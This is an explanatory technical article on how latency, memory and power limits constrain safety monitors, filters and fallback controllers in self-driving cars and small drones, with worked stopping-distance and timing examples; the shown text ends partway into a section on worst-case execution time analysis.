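# Latency, memory and compute limits on safety mechanisms in self-driving cars and small drones

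## What is a safety layer, and what hardware does it run on?

A safety layer is software or hardware in a self-driving car or drone that checks, corrects or replaces commands from the main system that drives or flies the vehicle. The main system is complex, usually contains neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and nobody can fully prove what it will do. The safety layer is much smaller and is meant to catch the main system's errors, such as a planned path that runs into a cyclist, or a command that never arrives because the software has frozen.

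Catching an error helps only if the vehicle still has time to act. A safety layer must therefore always finish within milliseconds, often on a processor far slower than the main system's and with little memory and electrical power. These limits rule out some checking methods and allow only weaker versions of others. They also vary widely between vehicles. A robotaxi may carry a liquid-cooled computer in its trunk, while the flight controller of a nano-drone (a drone weighing under about 50 grams) may have 192 kilobytes of memory.

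### From sensor to motor

Suppose a car comes up behind a van that has stopped half in its lane. The car's cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, pick up the van. Perception software turns the raw signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Planning software then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Tungka and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses trajectories of 30 steps of a tenth of a second each, or three seconds of driving. Control software converts the trajectory into a steering angle and a braking force, and the steering motor and brakes carry these out, a stage called actuation. One round of sensing, computing and commanding the motors is a control cycle, which a vehicle repeats tens to thousands of times a second. A drone uses the same chain, except that it ends at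 the rotors.

Delays add up along this chain. *Arborist* (2026), a design for a chip that speeds up planning, notes that a delay in any one stage makes the whole response late. Timing requirements also get stricter closer to the motors. According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), perception needs a known upper limit on its delay, while actuation needs a response in under a millisecond.

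A monitor usually sits between planning and control. It only checks whether something is acceptable and raises an alarm if it is not. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a planner that produces two trajectories in every time step, one for normal driving and one for an emergency stop. A monitor checks both, for example for collisions with static objects. If either fails, the car follows the emergency-stop trajectory from the previous step, which has already passed the checks.

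A safety filter sits between the controller and the motors and changes an unsafe command into the nearest safe one. The simplest example is a limiter on steering force. If the lane-keeping software commands more force than the limit, the motor receives the limit instead. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* that such a limiter needs no cameras or object detection. It also lets moderate steering errors through, which the driver has to correct.

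de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give a more general definition of a component that replaces commands, which they call an enforcer. For each state s of the vehicle there is a set μ(s) of safe commands. If the main system's command α belongs to μ(s), the enforcer passes it on unchanged; otherwise it sends some member of μ(s) instead. (A safety filter, as the term is used here, sends the member closest to α.) Their example is a drone that must stay inside a virtual fence. Being inside the fence is not enough to count as safe, because a drone flying fast towards the boundary will coast across it whatever the next command is. They therefore work with a smaller set of states, those from which some command leads to another state in the same set. In practice this means keeping a margin from the fence equal to the distance the drone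 travels before it can turn back.

A fallback is a simpler controller or manoeuvre that takes over when the main system fails or a monitor rejects its output. A drone may hover, for example, and a car may make a controlled stop. The classic arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes as an advanced controller, a baseline controller with simple and transparent behaviour, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module is a monitor and the baseline controller is a fallback. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the monitor and fallback both run in a partition of the chip separate from the Linux system that hosts the neural network. The monitor checks the machine's physical state and whether the network's output is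 fresh, since a stale output means that Linux has missed a deadline.

Production cars combine these parts. Werling and colleagues describe BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. Its "comfort channel" plans using data from all sensors combined, while separate checks use one type of sensor each. If the car's state violates two or more of the safety constraints from these checks, the system switches to a fallback trajectory.

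### Why engineers verify the checker

De Niza and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute give two reasons for adding an enforcer rather than trying to prove the main system safe. Exhaustive verification, which covers every possible behaviour, does not scale to software of realistic size, and the behaviour of a machine-learning component is not known at design time. An enforcer is small and its designers specify it completely, so a proof is feasible. If the enforcer lets only safe commands through, the vehicle stays safe whatever the main system does. The proof assumes that the enforcer's inputs are correct. In their laboratory, six motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position, which a drone outdoors would have to estimate.

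Road testing alone is no substitute either. Werling and colleagues work through the van example with illustrative numbers and arrive at an allowed failure probability of 5 in 10 million encounters. Showing this by trial would take about two million encounters without one failure. Redundancy shrinks the task. In another of their examples, three sensors meet 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them, which gives estimated miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the car brakes whenever at least two sensors agree, it fails to brake with probability

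p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Testing the finished car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many, to show the same figure. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, so it would not hold if fog blinded a camera and a lidar together.

### Splitting a safety grade

The car industry has a formal rule for shifting the burden of proving safety onto a small part of the system. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers assign each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level sets how rigorously they must develop and test the part, with D the strictest. QM, the level below A, requires only ordinary quality management.

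In the standard, ASIL decomposition replaces one requirement with two redundant ones. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that each may carry a lower grade than the original if it can achieve the safety goal without the other and the two belong to sufficiently independent parts of the vehicle. Without that independence, both inherit the original grade. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification for machine learning in cars, describes how researchers applied this to a "safety cage". The complex driving function needs only ordinary quality management, while the simple cage around it carries the higher ASIL. The more demanding safety work then applies to perhaps a few thousand lines of code instead of a neural network.

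Splitting a requirement this way has limits. The split concerns systematic faults, meaning design errors that every copy of the product shares. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on work on the standard itself, stresses that the split does not lower the demands on hardware for random failures. Each part must also meet the requirement by itself, which is not always possible. Werling and colleagues had to keep all three sensor channels in their van example at ASIL B, because a single radar or camera sometimes misses a van. A steering limiter avoids this problem because it does not have to recognise anything.

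### The vocabulary of time, memory and power

Latency is the time from an event, such as light reaching a camera, to the output that responds to it. A car at 108 km/h covers three centimetres per millisecond, so it travels three metres during a latency of 100 milliseconds. Latency is different from the rate at which results arrive. In *NanoCockpit*, Cereda, Giusti and Palossi (2026) ran a neural network on a nano-drone 12, 24 and 48 times a second, and an image took 30.3 milliseconds to affect the flight controller at all three rates.

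Tail latency is the latency of the slowest few runs, for example the slowest one in a thousand. A program that runs 50 times a second has one such run every 20 seconds on average. Average latency can hide these slow runs. In *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), a test with a car-like robot, the controllers took about 0.4 milliseconds on average but more than roughly a millisecond in one run out of twenty. The robot's path planner averaged 59.8 milliseconds over 12 runs and ranged from 27.2 to 123 milliseconds.

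A deadline is the moment by which an output must arrive, and a correct output that arrives later counts as a failure. The deadline is usually the end of the control cycle, which lasts 20 milliseconds at 50 cycles a second. The vehicle's physics ultimately determines how late the deadline can be. For the fenced drone, de Niza and colleagues require the longest delay between sensing a position and correcting the movement to be short enough for the drone to stop before the fence.

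Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on given hardware. A check that normally needs 2 milliseconds but can need 12 must have 12 set aside in every cycle, even though 10 of them almost always go unused. The longest measured time is only a lower bound. Finding a true upper bound requires analyzing the program and the chip, and sometimes none is found. De Niza and colleagues ran their drone's checks on a general-purpose logic solver and sped it up with caching, but never obtained a guaranteed worst case. They had to add a small piece of code that makes the drone hover just before time runs out.

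Jitter is the variation in running time from one cycle to the next. Moller and colleagues define it as the largest deviation from the average, J = max |Tᵢ − T_avg|, where Tᵢ is the running time of cycle i. If five cycles take 10, 10, 11, 10 and 14 ms, the average is 11 ms and the jitter is 3 ms.

Memory footprint is the memory a program occupies, including its code, stored data and working space. A grey image of 160 by 160 pixels, at one byte per pixel, takes 25.6 kilobytes, which is 13% of the 192-kilobyte flight controller's working memory before any computation starts. One network that Cereda and colleagues tested estimates where a person stands relative to the drone and has 304,000 parameters. These take 304 kilobytes at one byte each, but would take 1.2 megabytes at four bytes each, a common format on larger computers. Small drones therefore depend on quantisation, which means storing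 a network's numbers with fewer bits.

The power budget is how much electrical power the computer may draw. A car's main computer may use 350 watts, about as much as a desktop gaming PC. On a nano-drone, the rotors use nearly all the power. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) puts the share left for electronics at 5–15% of the total, or about 100–200 milliwatts, roughly what a few small indicator lights use. The drone can carry less than 15 grams of extra equipment, which rules out lidar, and every added board shortens the flight.

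### From the robotaxi to the 27-gram drone

The most powerful onboard computers resemble those in data centres. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes custom chips that process raw data from lidar, radar and 13 cameras, and alone deliver over 1,000 trillion operations a second. Ordinary processors and graphics chips work beside them, in two parallel computers so that one can take over from the other. Waymo says its computing power has grown twentyfold in eight years. Mitchell (2026), in *Waymo taps AMD chips for autonomous driving compute*, reports that AMD's x86 processors, the type used in most PCs, will support perception, planning and vehicle control. NVIDIA (2025) offers car developers the DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer with similar arithmetic speed.

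Robots and larger drones often carry a compact module from NVIDIA's Jetson line. The table includes the older TX2, with figures from Zango and Lan, and the far stronger Thor T5000, with figures from TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*. The Arm Cortex-R52 is a processor core for tasks with hard deadlines, and Moller and colleagues ran their planner on one at 800 MHz. Its memory figure comes from *S32Z2 Safe and Secure High-Performance Real-Time Processors*, NXP's page for the chip, which has eight of these cores.

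The remaining rows describe the Crazyflie, a 27-gram drone that Cereda and colleagues found appears in more than 65% of recent research papers on nano-quadrotors. Its flight controller is the STM32F405, a microcontroller, which is a single cheap chip containing a processor and memory. Its memory figures come from *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026). Add-on boards carry a GAP8 or GAP9 chip to process camera images. *BlankSkip* (2026) gives the GAP8's clock speed and memory, and *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates* (2026) gives the figures for the GAP9. The other speeds and power figures for the drone's chips are from Zango and Lan.

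| Computer | Typical role | Memory | Peak speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2026 computer | Robotaxi, main system | Not disclosed | Over 1,000 trillion operations/s from the custom chips alone | Not disclosed |
| NVIDIA DRIVE AGX Thor | Car, main system | 64 GB | 1,000 trillion operations/s (8-bit) | 350 W |
| NVIDIA Jetson Thor T5000 | Robots and large drones | 128 GB | 2,070 trillion operations/s (4-bit) | 40–130 W |
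| NVIDIA Jetson TX2 | Drones above nano size | 8 GB | 1.3 trillion operations/s | 7.5 W |
| Arm Cortex-R52 in NXP S32Z2 | Car, safety processor | 19 MB on the chip, shared by eight cores | 800 MHz | Not listed |
| GAP9 | Nano-drone, vision | 1.5 MB + 128 kB on the chip, 32 MB beside it | 370 MHz; 220 billion operations/s | Under 0.1 W |
| GAP8 | Nano-drone, vision | 512 kB + 64 kB on the chip, 8 MB beside it | 175 MHz; 20 billion operations/s | 0.086 W |
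| STM32F405 | Nano-drone, flight control | 192 kB, plus 1 MB of flash storage | 168 MHz; under 0.5 billion operations/s | 0.1 W |

The speeds are somewhat unreliable because they are peak values and makers count different things. The GAP9's 220 billion operations a second include those of a special unit that runs neural networks with 8-bit numbers. Zango and Lan list the same chip at 3 billion floating-point operations a second, about seventy times fewer.

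Even so, computing power varies widely within a single car. The Orin, NVIDIA's previous chip for cars, performs up to 254 trillion operations a second. The same chip contains a safety island, a small and highly reliable processor that runs safety functions separately from the main computer. NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Orin Development Platform* (2025) lists the island as four pairs of Cortex-R52 cores in lockstep, meaning both cores in a pair execute the same instructions so that the hardware can compare the results, and the eight cores do only the work of four. The island is rated ASIL D, and the chip as a whole is rated ASIL B.

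A carmaker can also put the checker on a separate chip such as the S32Z2. According to NXP, the fastest unit on that chip, a signal processor, reaches 25 billion operations a second, about 1/40,000 of the DRIVE AGX Thor's peak. This ratio overstates the difference for a typical check, because comparisons and branching logic run on ordinary processor cores and gain little from hardware for neural networks. That caveat doesn't apply to memory, where the Thor's 64 gigabytes are about 3,400 times the chip's 19 megabytes. Less software is available for safety processors, too. Moller and colleagues found that Zephyr, the small real-time operating system on their safety processor, lacks parts of the standard C++ library, so they had to replace the usual geometry code with a lighter package.

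On the Crazyflie, the STM32F405 already runs stabilisation and position estimation, so a safety layer placed there has to fit in the part of its 192 kilobytes of memory that those tasks leave free. The GAP8 next to it has at least forty times the arithmetic speed, but the camera network needs most of that capacity.

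## How much time is there to react?

The time a vehicle has to sense an obstacle and respond depends on how far away the obstacle is when the sensors detect it, how fast the vehicle is moving and how hard it can brake. A safety layer gets only part of that time, because sensing, planning and the brakes need the rest.

### The stopping condition

Before a vehicle comes to a stop it covers two stretches of road. It travels the first at full speed, while the computer works and the brakes have not yet begun to act, and the second while slowing down. It stops in time if the two stretches together are no longer than the distance to the obstacle:

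(T_comp + T_data + T_mech) × v + v² / (2a) ≤ D

T_comp is the computing time from sensor input to command, T_data is the time the command spends on the vehicle's data bus, and T_mech is the time before the brakes start to act. v is the speed, a is the deceleration, and D is the distance to the object when a sensor registers it. The formula assumes that the object is stationary.

*Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives these values for the small driverless shuttles that the company PerceptIn ran at places such as tourist sites and a university campus. A shuttle typically drives at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) and brakes at about 4 m/s². The data bus adds a delay of about 1 millisecond, and the mechanical parts add about 19. Braking alone takes 5.6² / 8 = 3.9 metres, so even with an infinitely fast computer, the shuttle could not stop in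 time to avoid an object 3.5 metres away.

The computer took 164 milliseconds on average. Adding 20 for the bus and the mechanics gives 184 milliseconds, in which the shuttle rolls 1.0 metre, so it needs about 5 metres in all. In the worst case the computer took 740 milliseconds. The shuttle then rolls 4.3 metres before it begins to brake, which is further than the braking itself takes, and needs 8.2 metres. (The paper gives 8.3, because it rounds the braking distance up to 4 metres.)

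Solving the condition for T_comp gives the time available for computation, which shrinks quickly as objects get closer. The computer has 351 milliseconds for an object 6 metres away, 173 milliseconds for one at 5 metres, and 84 milliseconds for one at 4.5 metres. A vehicle therefore has no single correct deadline, even at constant speed.

The delays come from a 2020 machine with a desktop graphics card and are now out of date, but their distribution is still instructive. Almost half of the computing time went on sensing, mainly on processing camera images before any recognition began, while planning took about 1%. The fastest run took 149 milliseconds, close to the average, but there was a long tail of slower runs. Much of the variation came from the scene. The software that locates the shuttle tracks visual features from one image to the next, and when the view changes a lot, it has to extract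 new features in every image, which takes longer.

The mechanical delay of 19 milliseconds applies to this shuttle, and other vehicles would need their own measurements. In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) put motion sensors on the steering wheels of a remote operator and a parked test car. The full loop, from the operator's hand to the car and back to the operator's screen, took about 500 milliseconds. Up to 60% of that time passed between the operator turning the remote steering wheel and the car's steering wheel moving. This portion includes delays from the mobile network and some software, so it gives only an upper limit on the mechanical delay, but that limit is far above 19 milliseconds.

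Delay accounts for a smaller share of stopping distance at higher speeds, because the distance travelled during the delay grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. For the shuttle, a 184-millisecond delay accounts for about a fifth of the stopping distance. A car at 108 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² travels 5.5 metres during the same delay and another 56 metres while braking, so the delay accounts for about 9% of the total.

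### The path that bypasses the computer

PerceptIn's engineers added a safety layer that bypasses the main computer. Radar, and sonar where available, measure the distance to the nearest object in the shuttle's path. Their signals go straight to the control unit that operates the brakes and override the main computer's commands. Yu and colleagues call this the reactive path, and they call the normal chain of cameras, perception and planning the proactive path.

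The reactive path responds in as little as 30 milliseconds, during which the shuttle rolls 17 centimetres. The shuttle can therefore stop for objects 4.1 metres away, close to the physical limit of 3.9 metres. With the main system, it needs 5 metres on an average run and over 8 metres on the worst run.

Yu and colleagues say the shuttle needs the radar path for when the computer takes too long or the vision software misses an object. They point out that ordinary redundancy, in which a second copy of the computer repeats the work, helps with neither problem. The copy would be slow in the same scenes and would miss the same objects. The radar path avoids both problems because it uses different sensors and does almost no computing.

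The emergency brake only stops the vehicle for the nearest object. It cannot plan a way around it, and passengers notice the abrupt stop. The main system's speed therefore still matters, because a faster computer reduces how often the emergency brake is needed. In PerceptIn's field data, the shuttles stayed on the main system's proactive path more than 90% of the time.

### The top safe speed of a drone

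The same condition also gives a speed limit. If T is the total delay, the highest speed from which a vehicle can still stop within the distance D is

v = −aT + √(a²T² + 2aD)

With no reaction delay, a small drone that detects obstacles 4 metres ahead and can brake at 6 m/s² could fly at up to 6.9 m/s and still stop in time. With 50 milliseconds of delay the limit is 6.6 m/s, and with 250 milliseconds it is 5.6 m/s. A safety check that added 200 milliseconds to a 50-millisecond delay would therefore reduce the drone's maximum safe speed by about a sixth. To regain that speed, the drone would need to detect obstacles about 5.3 metres ahead.

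For a safety layer, D has to be the distance at which detection is certain, which may be much shorter than the distance at which detection usually works. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) describes a safety layer that detects every obstacle up to a known distance. The vehicle has to assume that an obstacle stands just beyond that distance, so it must be able to stop within the known distance minus the distance it travels during the computing delay.

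Drones often swerve instead of braking, so their available reaction time has to be calculated differently. *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, an early general analysis of the problem, derives how much perception delay a robot can tolerate if it keeps its forward speed and can only move sideways to avoid fixed obstacles. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends this to quadrotors, which have to tilt before they can accelerate sideways. It also counts the camera's frame interval as part of the delay. At 30 images a second, an obstacle that appears just after one image isn't captured until the next, 33 milliseconds later.

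When a drone swerves to avoid an obstacle, delay may matter less than agility. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), each extra metre of detection range raises the permitted closing speed by 1/(t_lat + t_evade), where t_lat is the delay and t_evade = 2√(R/a) is the time needed to move sideways by a clearance R at acceleration a. With a clearance of half a metre and a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 0.58 seconds. Each extra metre of range then raises the permitted closing speed by 1.6 m/s at 50 milliseconds of delay and by 1.2 m/s at 250 milliseconds. If the obstacle is flying towards the drone, its speed counts towards the closing speed. The paper concludes that radar helps a small drone at short range mainly because it keeps its detection range in poor visibility, and less because it is fast.

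### Where the 100-millisecond target comes from

Papers on computers for self-driving cars often state that the system must respond within 100 milliseconds. An influential source for this figure is *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which required a car to process the traffic situation within 100 milliseconds, at least once every 100 milliseconds. The researchers acknowledged that the real requirement was "still largely undefined" and based theirs on human reactions. They reasoned that a car should be safer than a human driver, whose fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 milliseconds, so it should need less than 100. They added that the figure agreed with published material from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and Udacity, an online school that had built a self-driving car.

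The weak point is the "fastest possible action", for which Lin and colleagues cite two works. One is on human-computer interaction. The other, *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), reports a laboratory experiment that involved no driving or braking. Participants saw photographs for 20 milliseconds each and had to decide whether they contained an animal. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, electrodes detected a difference in brain activity between photographs with and without animals. The experimenters used brain signals because reaction times also include the time to carry out a movement. Their result is therefore the time a brain needs to sort a picture.

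The driving studies that Lin and colleagues cite give much longer times. Drivers took 600 milliseconds to react when they expected an interruption and 850 milliseconds when they did not. In another study, drivers took 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator, 1.64 seconds to begin steering and 2.2 seconds to reach full braking. By these figures, a car that responds in 300 milliseconds is much faster than a human driver. They support a target well under 600 milliseconds, but not 100 milliseconds specifically.

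Later papers repeated the number without its qualification. *Driving Scenario Perception-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, cites Lin and colleagues for the claim that the fastest action "by a human driver" usually takes longer than 100 milliseconds.

Simulations give some independent support for a limit in this region, at least for particular driving software. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) delayed the commands of a camera-based driving network in the CARLA city simulator. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed at least 91% of its routes. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply, and at 200 milliseconds, the car completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in 83 to 100% of runs. Each setting had only 12 runs, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

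Other software tolerates longer delays. In a similar test, *SWIFT* (2026) reports a driving score of 75.6 at a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000. That system still drove, though badly, at more than twice the delay that made Weng and Yun's network fail almost completely. In both experiments the car also made decisions less often as the delay grew, which may explain part of the drop in performance.

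Speeding up the network can make driving less safe. When Weng and Yun shrank the camera images to three quarters of their width and height, which makes the network faster, the car ran more red lights, because traffic lights are small. Lane keeping hardly changed. Using full resolution only near traffic lights cut red-light violations from 42 to 15 within the same limit on delay.

### What current systems achieve

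Lin and colleagues' measurements are now dated, but they show how much processing time depended on the choice of chip. On a server with ordinary processors, the slowest one in 10,000 runs of their driving software took 9.1 seconds. With graphics chips and specialised chips, this fell to 16.1 milliseconds, a figure partly calculated from published chip designs rather than measured on a complete machine. It covers only image processing, not the time taken by the camera or the brakes.

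*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production car's driving computer, developed by Sony Honda Mobility and Honda. The computer takes an average of 296 milliseconds to get from camera shutter to planned trajectory, with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds and a design budget of 350. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 8 metres in that time. Motion control and the brakes add further delay. The computer produces a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds, which meets Lin and colleagues' target for frequency, but its delay is about three times their target. The engineers measured these times in stationary and predefined scenarios, and they expect more variation in dense traffic.

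Large neural networks leave less time to react. SWIFT takes 941.5 milliseconds to fully update its picture of the car's surroundings, so it lets the car act on a stored picture updated with the latest camera images, which takes 109.9 milliseconds. NVIDIA's reasoning model for driving takes 160 to 190 milliseconds. Waymo reports that it has significantly lowered the delay from camera pixels to actuation "across every percentile", which would include the slow runs, but gives no figure in milliseconds.

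In small vehicles, moving data can take longer than computing. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a model car with a microcontroller that drives on a printed track of about three by three metres. Its neural network takes 2.5 milliseconds to run, so doubling the network's speed would save about one millisecond. The median time from taking an image to changing the motor signal was 59.5 milliseconds. One image in twenty took longer than 118.7 milliseconds, and the slowest took 308.1.

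### Slow runs and dangerous moments

A vehicle with an average delay of 100 milliseconds may respond more slowly than that when a child runs into the road. Lin and colleagues concluded that designers should judge a system by its tail latency, the delay in its slowest runs. On their server, the positioning software averaged 41 milliseconds, well inside the target, but its slowest one in 10,000 runs took 294 milliseconds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that tail latency does not measure safety either.

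The evidence comes from test cars of the robotaxi company Pony.ai. Over three months, the researchers recorded more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving, including the running time of every software module for every frame of sensor data. Perception took 74% of the computer's response time. The later paper divides this into 65% for lidar and 9% for other sensors, and attributes 23% of the response time to planning and control and 3% to locating the car on its map. The cars used an Intel server processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip from 2017, so these proportions are also out of date.

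The findings about late perception are more durable. The lidar delivered a frame every 100 milliseconds. If perception took longer than that, the next frame had to wait, as did every module that depended on the result, and the total response time rose much more steeply. This is a better reason for a 100-millisecond limit than human reflexes are, although it applies to only one stage of the chain and depends on the lidar's frame rate. Either a few isolated frames were late, or more than 100 in a row, which is over ten seconds of driving. A burst of 100 late frames in a 20-minute drive is less than 1% of all frames, so the 99th-percentile latency could still be within the limit.

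The longest running times typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents, because close and densely packed objects reflect more laser pulses and so give the software more data to process. In one incident, an SUV crossed a junction at high speed as the test car was about to enter it. The test car recognised the SUV within one lidar interval and braked hard. According to Zhao and colleagues, slightly slower perception would have led to a collision.

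They therefore proposed a safety score that judges each frame by the situation in which it occurred. It starts from a published safe-distance rule, under which the distance a car needs is d_min = αt² + βt + γ, where t is the response time for the current frame. The three coefficients come from the car's speed v, the hardest acceleration a₊ that it might apply before it responds, and the braking a₋ that it can count on:

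α = a₊/2 + a₊²/(2a₋),  β = v + v·a₊/a₋,  γ = v²/(2a₋)

If a₊ is zero, this becomes the stopping condition for the shuttle. The score also uses a response window θ, the time available before the distance to the other vehicle becomes too short:

score = σ × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] if t < θ
score = η × [α(θ² − t²) + β(θ − t)] otherwise

If θ is the response time that would use up exactly the distance available, the bracketed term is the spare distance in metres, which is negative when the car responds too late. The weights σ and η set the size of the reward for responding early and the penalty for responding late. Zhao and colleagues suggest 0.05 and 0.1 respectively, because most emergencies in their tests happened when t exceeded θ, and responding even earlier added little safety.

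For example, a car at 10 m/s with a₊ = 2 m/s², a₋ = 5 m/s² and a window of 300 milliseconds has α = 1.4 and β = 14. A response in 100 milliseconds leaves 2.9 metres to spare and scores +0.15, while one in 500 milliseconds is 3.0 metres short and scores −0.30. The two response times average exactly 300 milliseconds, which looks acceptable even though the second response is too late.

Zhao and colleagues compared five ways of dividing the software between processor and graphics chip, and found a different one was best depending on whether they used the safety score, tail latency, average latency or maximum latency. The comparison used the company's own simulator, and the developer chooses the safety score's weights, so it is stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters than that the score is right. The score also has no threshold between safe and unsafe. Their later paper optimises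 perception latency instead.

Their objection to statistics is sound if slow frames and dangerous moments tend to coincide. PerceptIn's positioning software slowed down in changing scenes, which suggests that they do. The objection does not apply to a guaranteed upper limit on t. If t can never exceed the smallest θ the car will meet, the bracket stays positive in every frame.

### Checking in series and in parallel

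A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car has 3.9 metres left before it must start braking. It covers that distance in 280 milliseconds, and the whole chain has to finish within that time. The illustrative split below divides the main computing time between perception and planning in roughly the proportions that Pony.ai measured.

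| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Camera exposure and transfer | 50 ms |
| Perception and positioning | 120 ms |
| Planning and control | 35 ms |
| Safety check | 10 ms |
| Data bus and brake response | 65 ms |
| Total | 280 ms |

A checker in series runs after the planner finishes, and the brakes can't respond until the checker is done. The checker has 10 milliseconds here, which must cover even its slowest run. If perception runs 10% over its share, the extra 12 milliseconds use up all of the checker's time.

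The car can gain more time by slowing down. Giving the checker 50 milliseconds instead of 10 requires slowing only from 50 km/h to about 49, because most of the stopping distance is braking. A check that takes half a second would require slowing to about 41 km/h.

A checker in parallel starts when the sensor data arrive and works while the main system is still perceiving and planning. The delays then combine differently:

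in series: T = T_sense + T_main + T_check + T_act
in parallel: T = T_sense + max(T_main, T_check) + T_compare + T_act

With the figures above, the checker may now take up to T_main, which is 155 milliseconds, without delaying anything, and the 10 milliseconds remain for comparing its result with the plan. Because the checker cannot inspect a trajectory that does not exist yet, it has to do its heavy computation on something else, such as finding out from the raw sensor data which parts of the road are free. Alternatively, the car can start to follow the plan while the check is still running. It would then follow a bad plan until the check finishes, and at 50 km/h it travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds.

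PerceptIn's radar path is a parallel checker that overrides the main system without comparing the two. The Honda computer compares two complete plans. A single neural network normally drives the car, while a conventional chain of separate modules plans its own trajectory and checks whether the network follows the route and the traffic rules. If the network does not, the final stage uses the lane chosen by the conventional plan.

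Comparing the two plans only makes sense if they describe the same moment. The engineers stamp all data with the camera exposure time and combine results that have the same timestamp. Their earlier design merged results on a fixed 100-millisecond cycle, so one late input could delay everything by a full cycle. Saito and colleagues do not give a proven upper limit on the new design's delay.

Running two programs in parallel also saves less time if they share a chip. When PerceptIn ran positioning and object recognition on the same graphics chip, recognition took 120 milliseconds. After the engineers moved positioning to a separate chip, recognition took 77 milliseconds. At Honda, two perception systems overloaded one chip, so the planner had to run on a second chip, and the connection between the two had unpredictable delays. The engineers moved the less important perception system to the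 second chip and the planner back to the first.

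## How is it shown that a check always finishes in time?

To rely on a check, engineers need an upper limit on its running time. They can calculate the limit from the program and the processor, or estimate it from measurements. Neither method works well on the fast chips that run a vehicle's main system, so designers also add mechanisms that detect late results while the vehicle is moving.

### A slower processor with a better worst case

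Moller and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built a monitor called a supervisor. The planner runs on a powerful computer with an ordinary operating system and sends each trajectory to the supervisor, which runs on a separate 800 MHz Cortex-R52. The supervisor tests whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, for example whether a curve is too tight for the steering, and scores how plausible the trajectory is. The researchers timed 800 of these checks on the Cortex-R52 and repeated them on a 5.1 GHz desktop processor.

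| | Cortex-R52 | Desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time | 1.09 ms | 0.11 ms |
| Average time | 1.10 ms | 0.17 ms |
| Longest time | 1.20 ms | 1.53 ms |
| Jitter | 0.10 ms (9% of the average) | 1.36 ms (779% of the average) |

The desktop processor was six times faster on average, but its slowest run took 27% longer than the slowest run on the Cortex-R52. A time budget of twice each processor's average would have covered the slowest run on the Cortex-R52, but the slowest run on the desktop processor would have taken more than four times its budget.

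A delay of 1.53 milliseconds is harmless if a new trajectory arrives every 100 milliseconds, but the true worst case may be longer. The two machines also ran different operating systems, Ubuntu Linux on the desktop and Zephyr on the Cortex-R52, so the comparison does not show how much of the jitter came from the processor.

The Cortex-R52 remained steady in three longer runs of 10,000 trajectories each. The few outliers did not occur at particular trajectories, so Moller and colleagues suspect they came from competition for memory or from interrupts, which are signals that make a processor briefly stop its work to handle something else.

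The supervisor's check has steady timing, but it does not yet cover collisions, the most obvious danger. The researchers left collision checking out because the embedded hardware has limited computing power. They plan a simplified version that tests whether boxes drawn around the car and other objects overlap at certain moments. There may be time for this test, since the existing check uses only about 1% of a 100-millisecond cycle.

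### Calculating the limit

Static analysis finds an upper limit on a check's running time without running the program. The analyst works out the maximum number of times each loop can repeat, uses a model of the processor to assign each instruction a longest possible time, and adds up the times along the slowest path. For example, a loop that repeats at most 30 times and contains 200 instructions of at most 4 clock cycles each takes at most 24,000 cycles, or 30 microseconds at 800 MHz. This limit holds for every input, as long as the loop counts and the processor model are correct.

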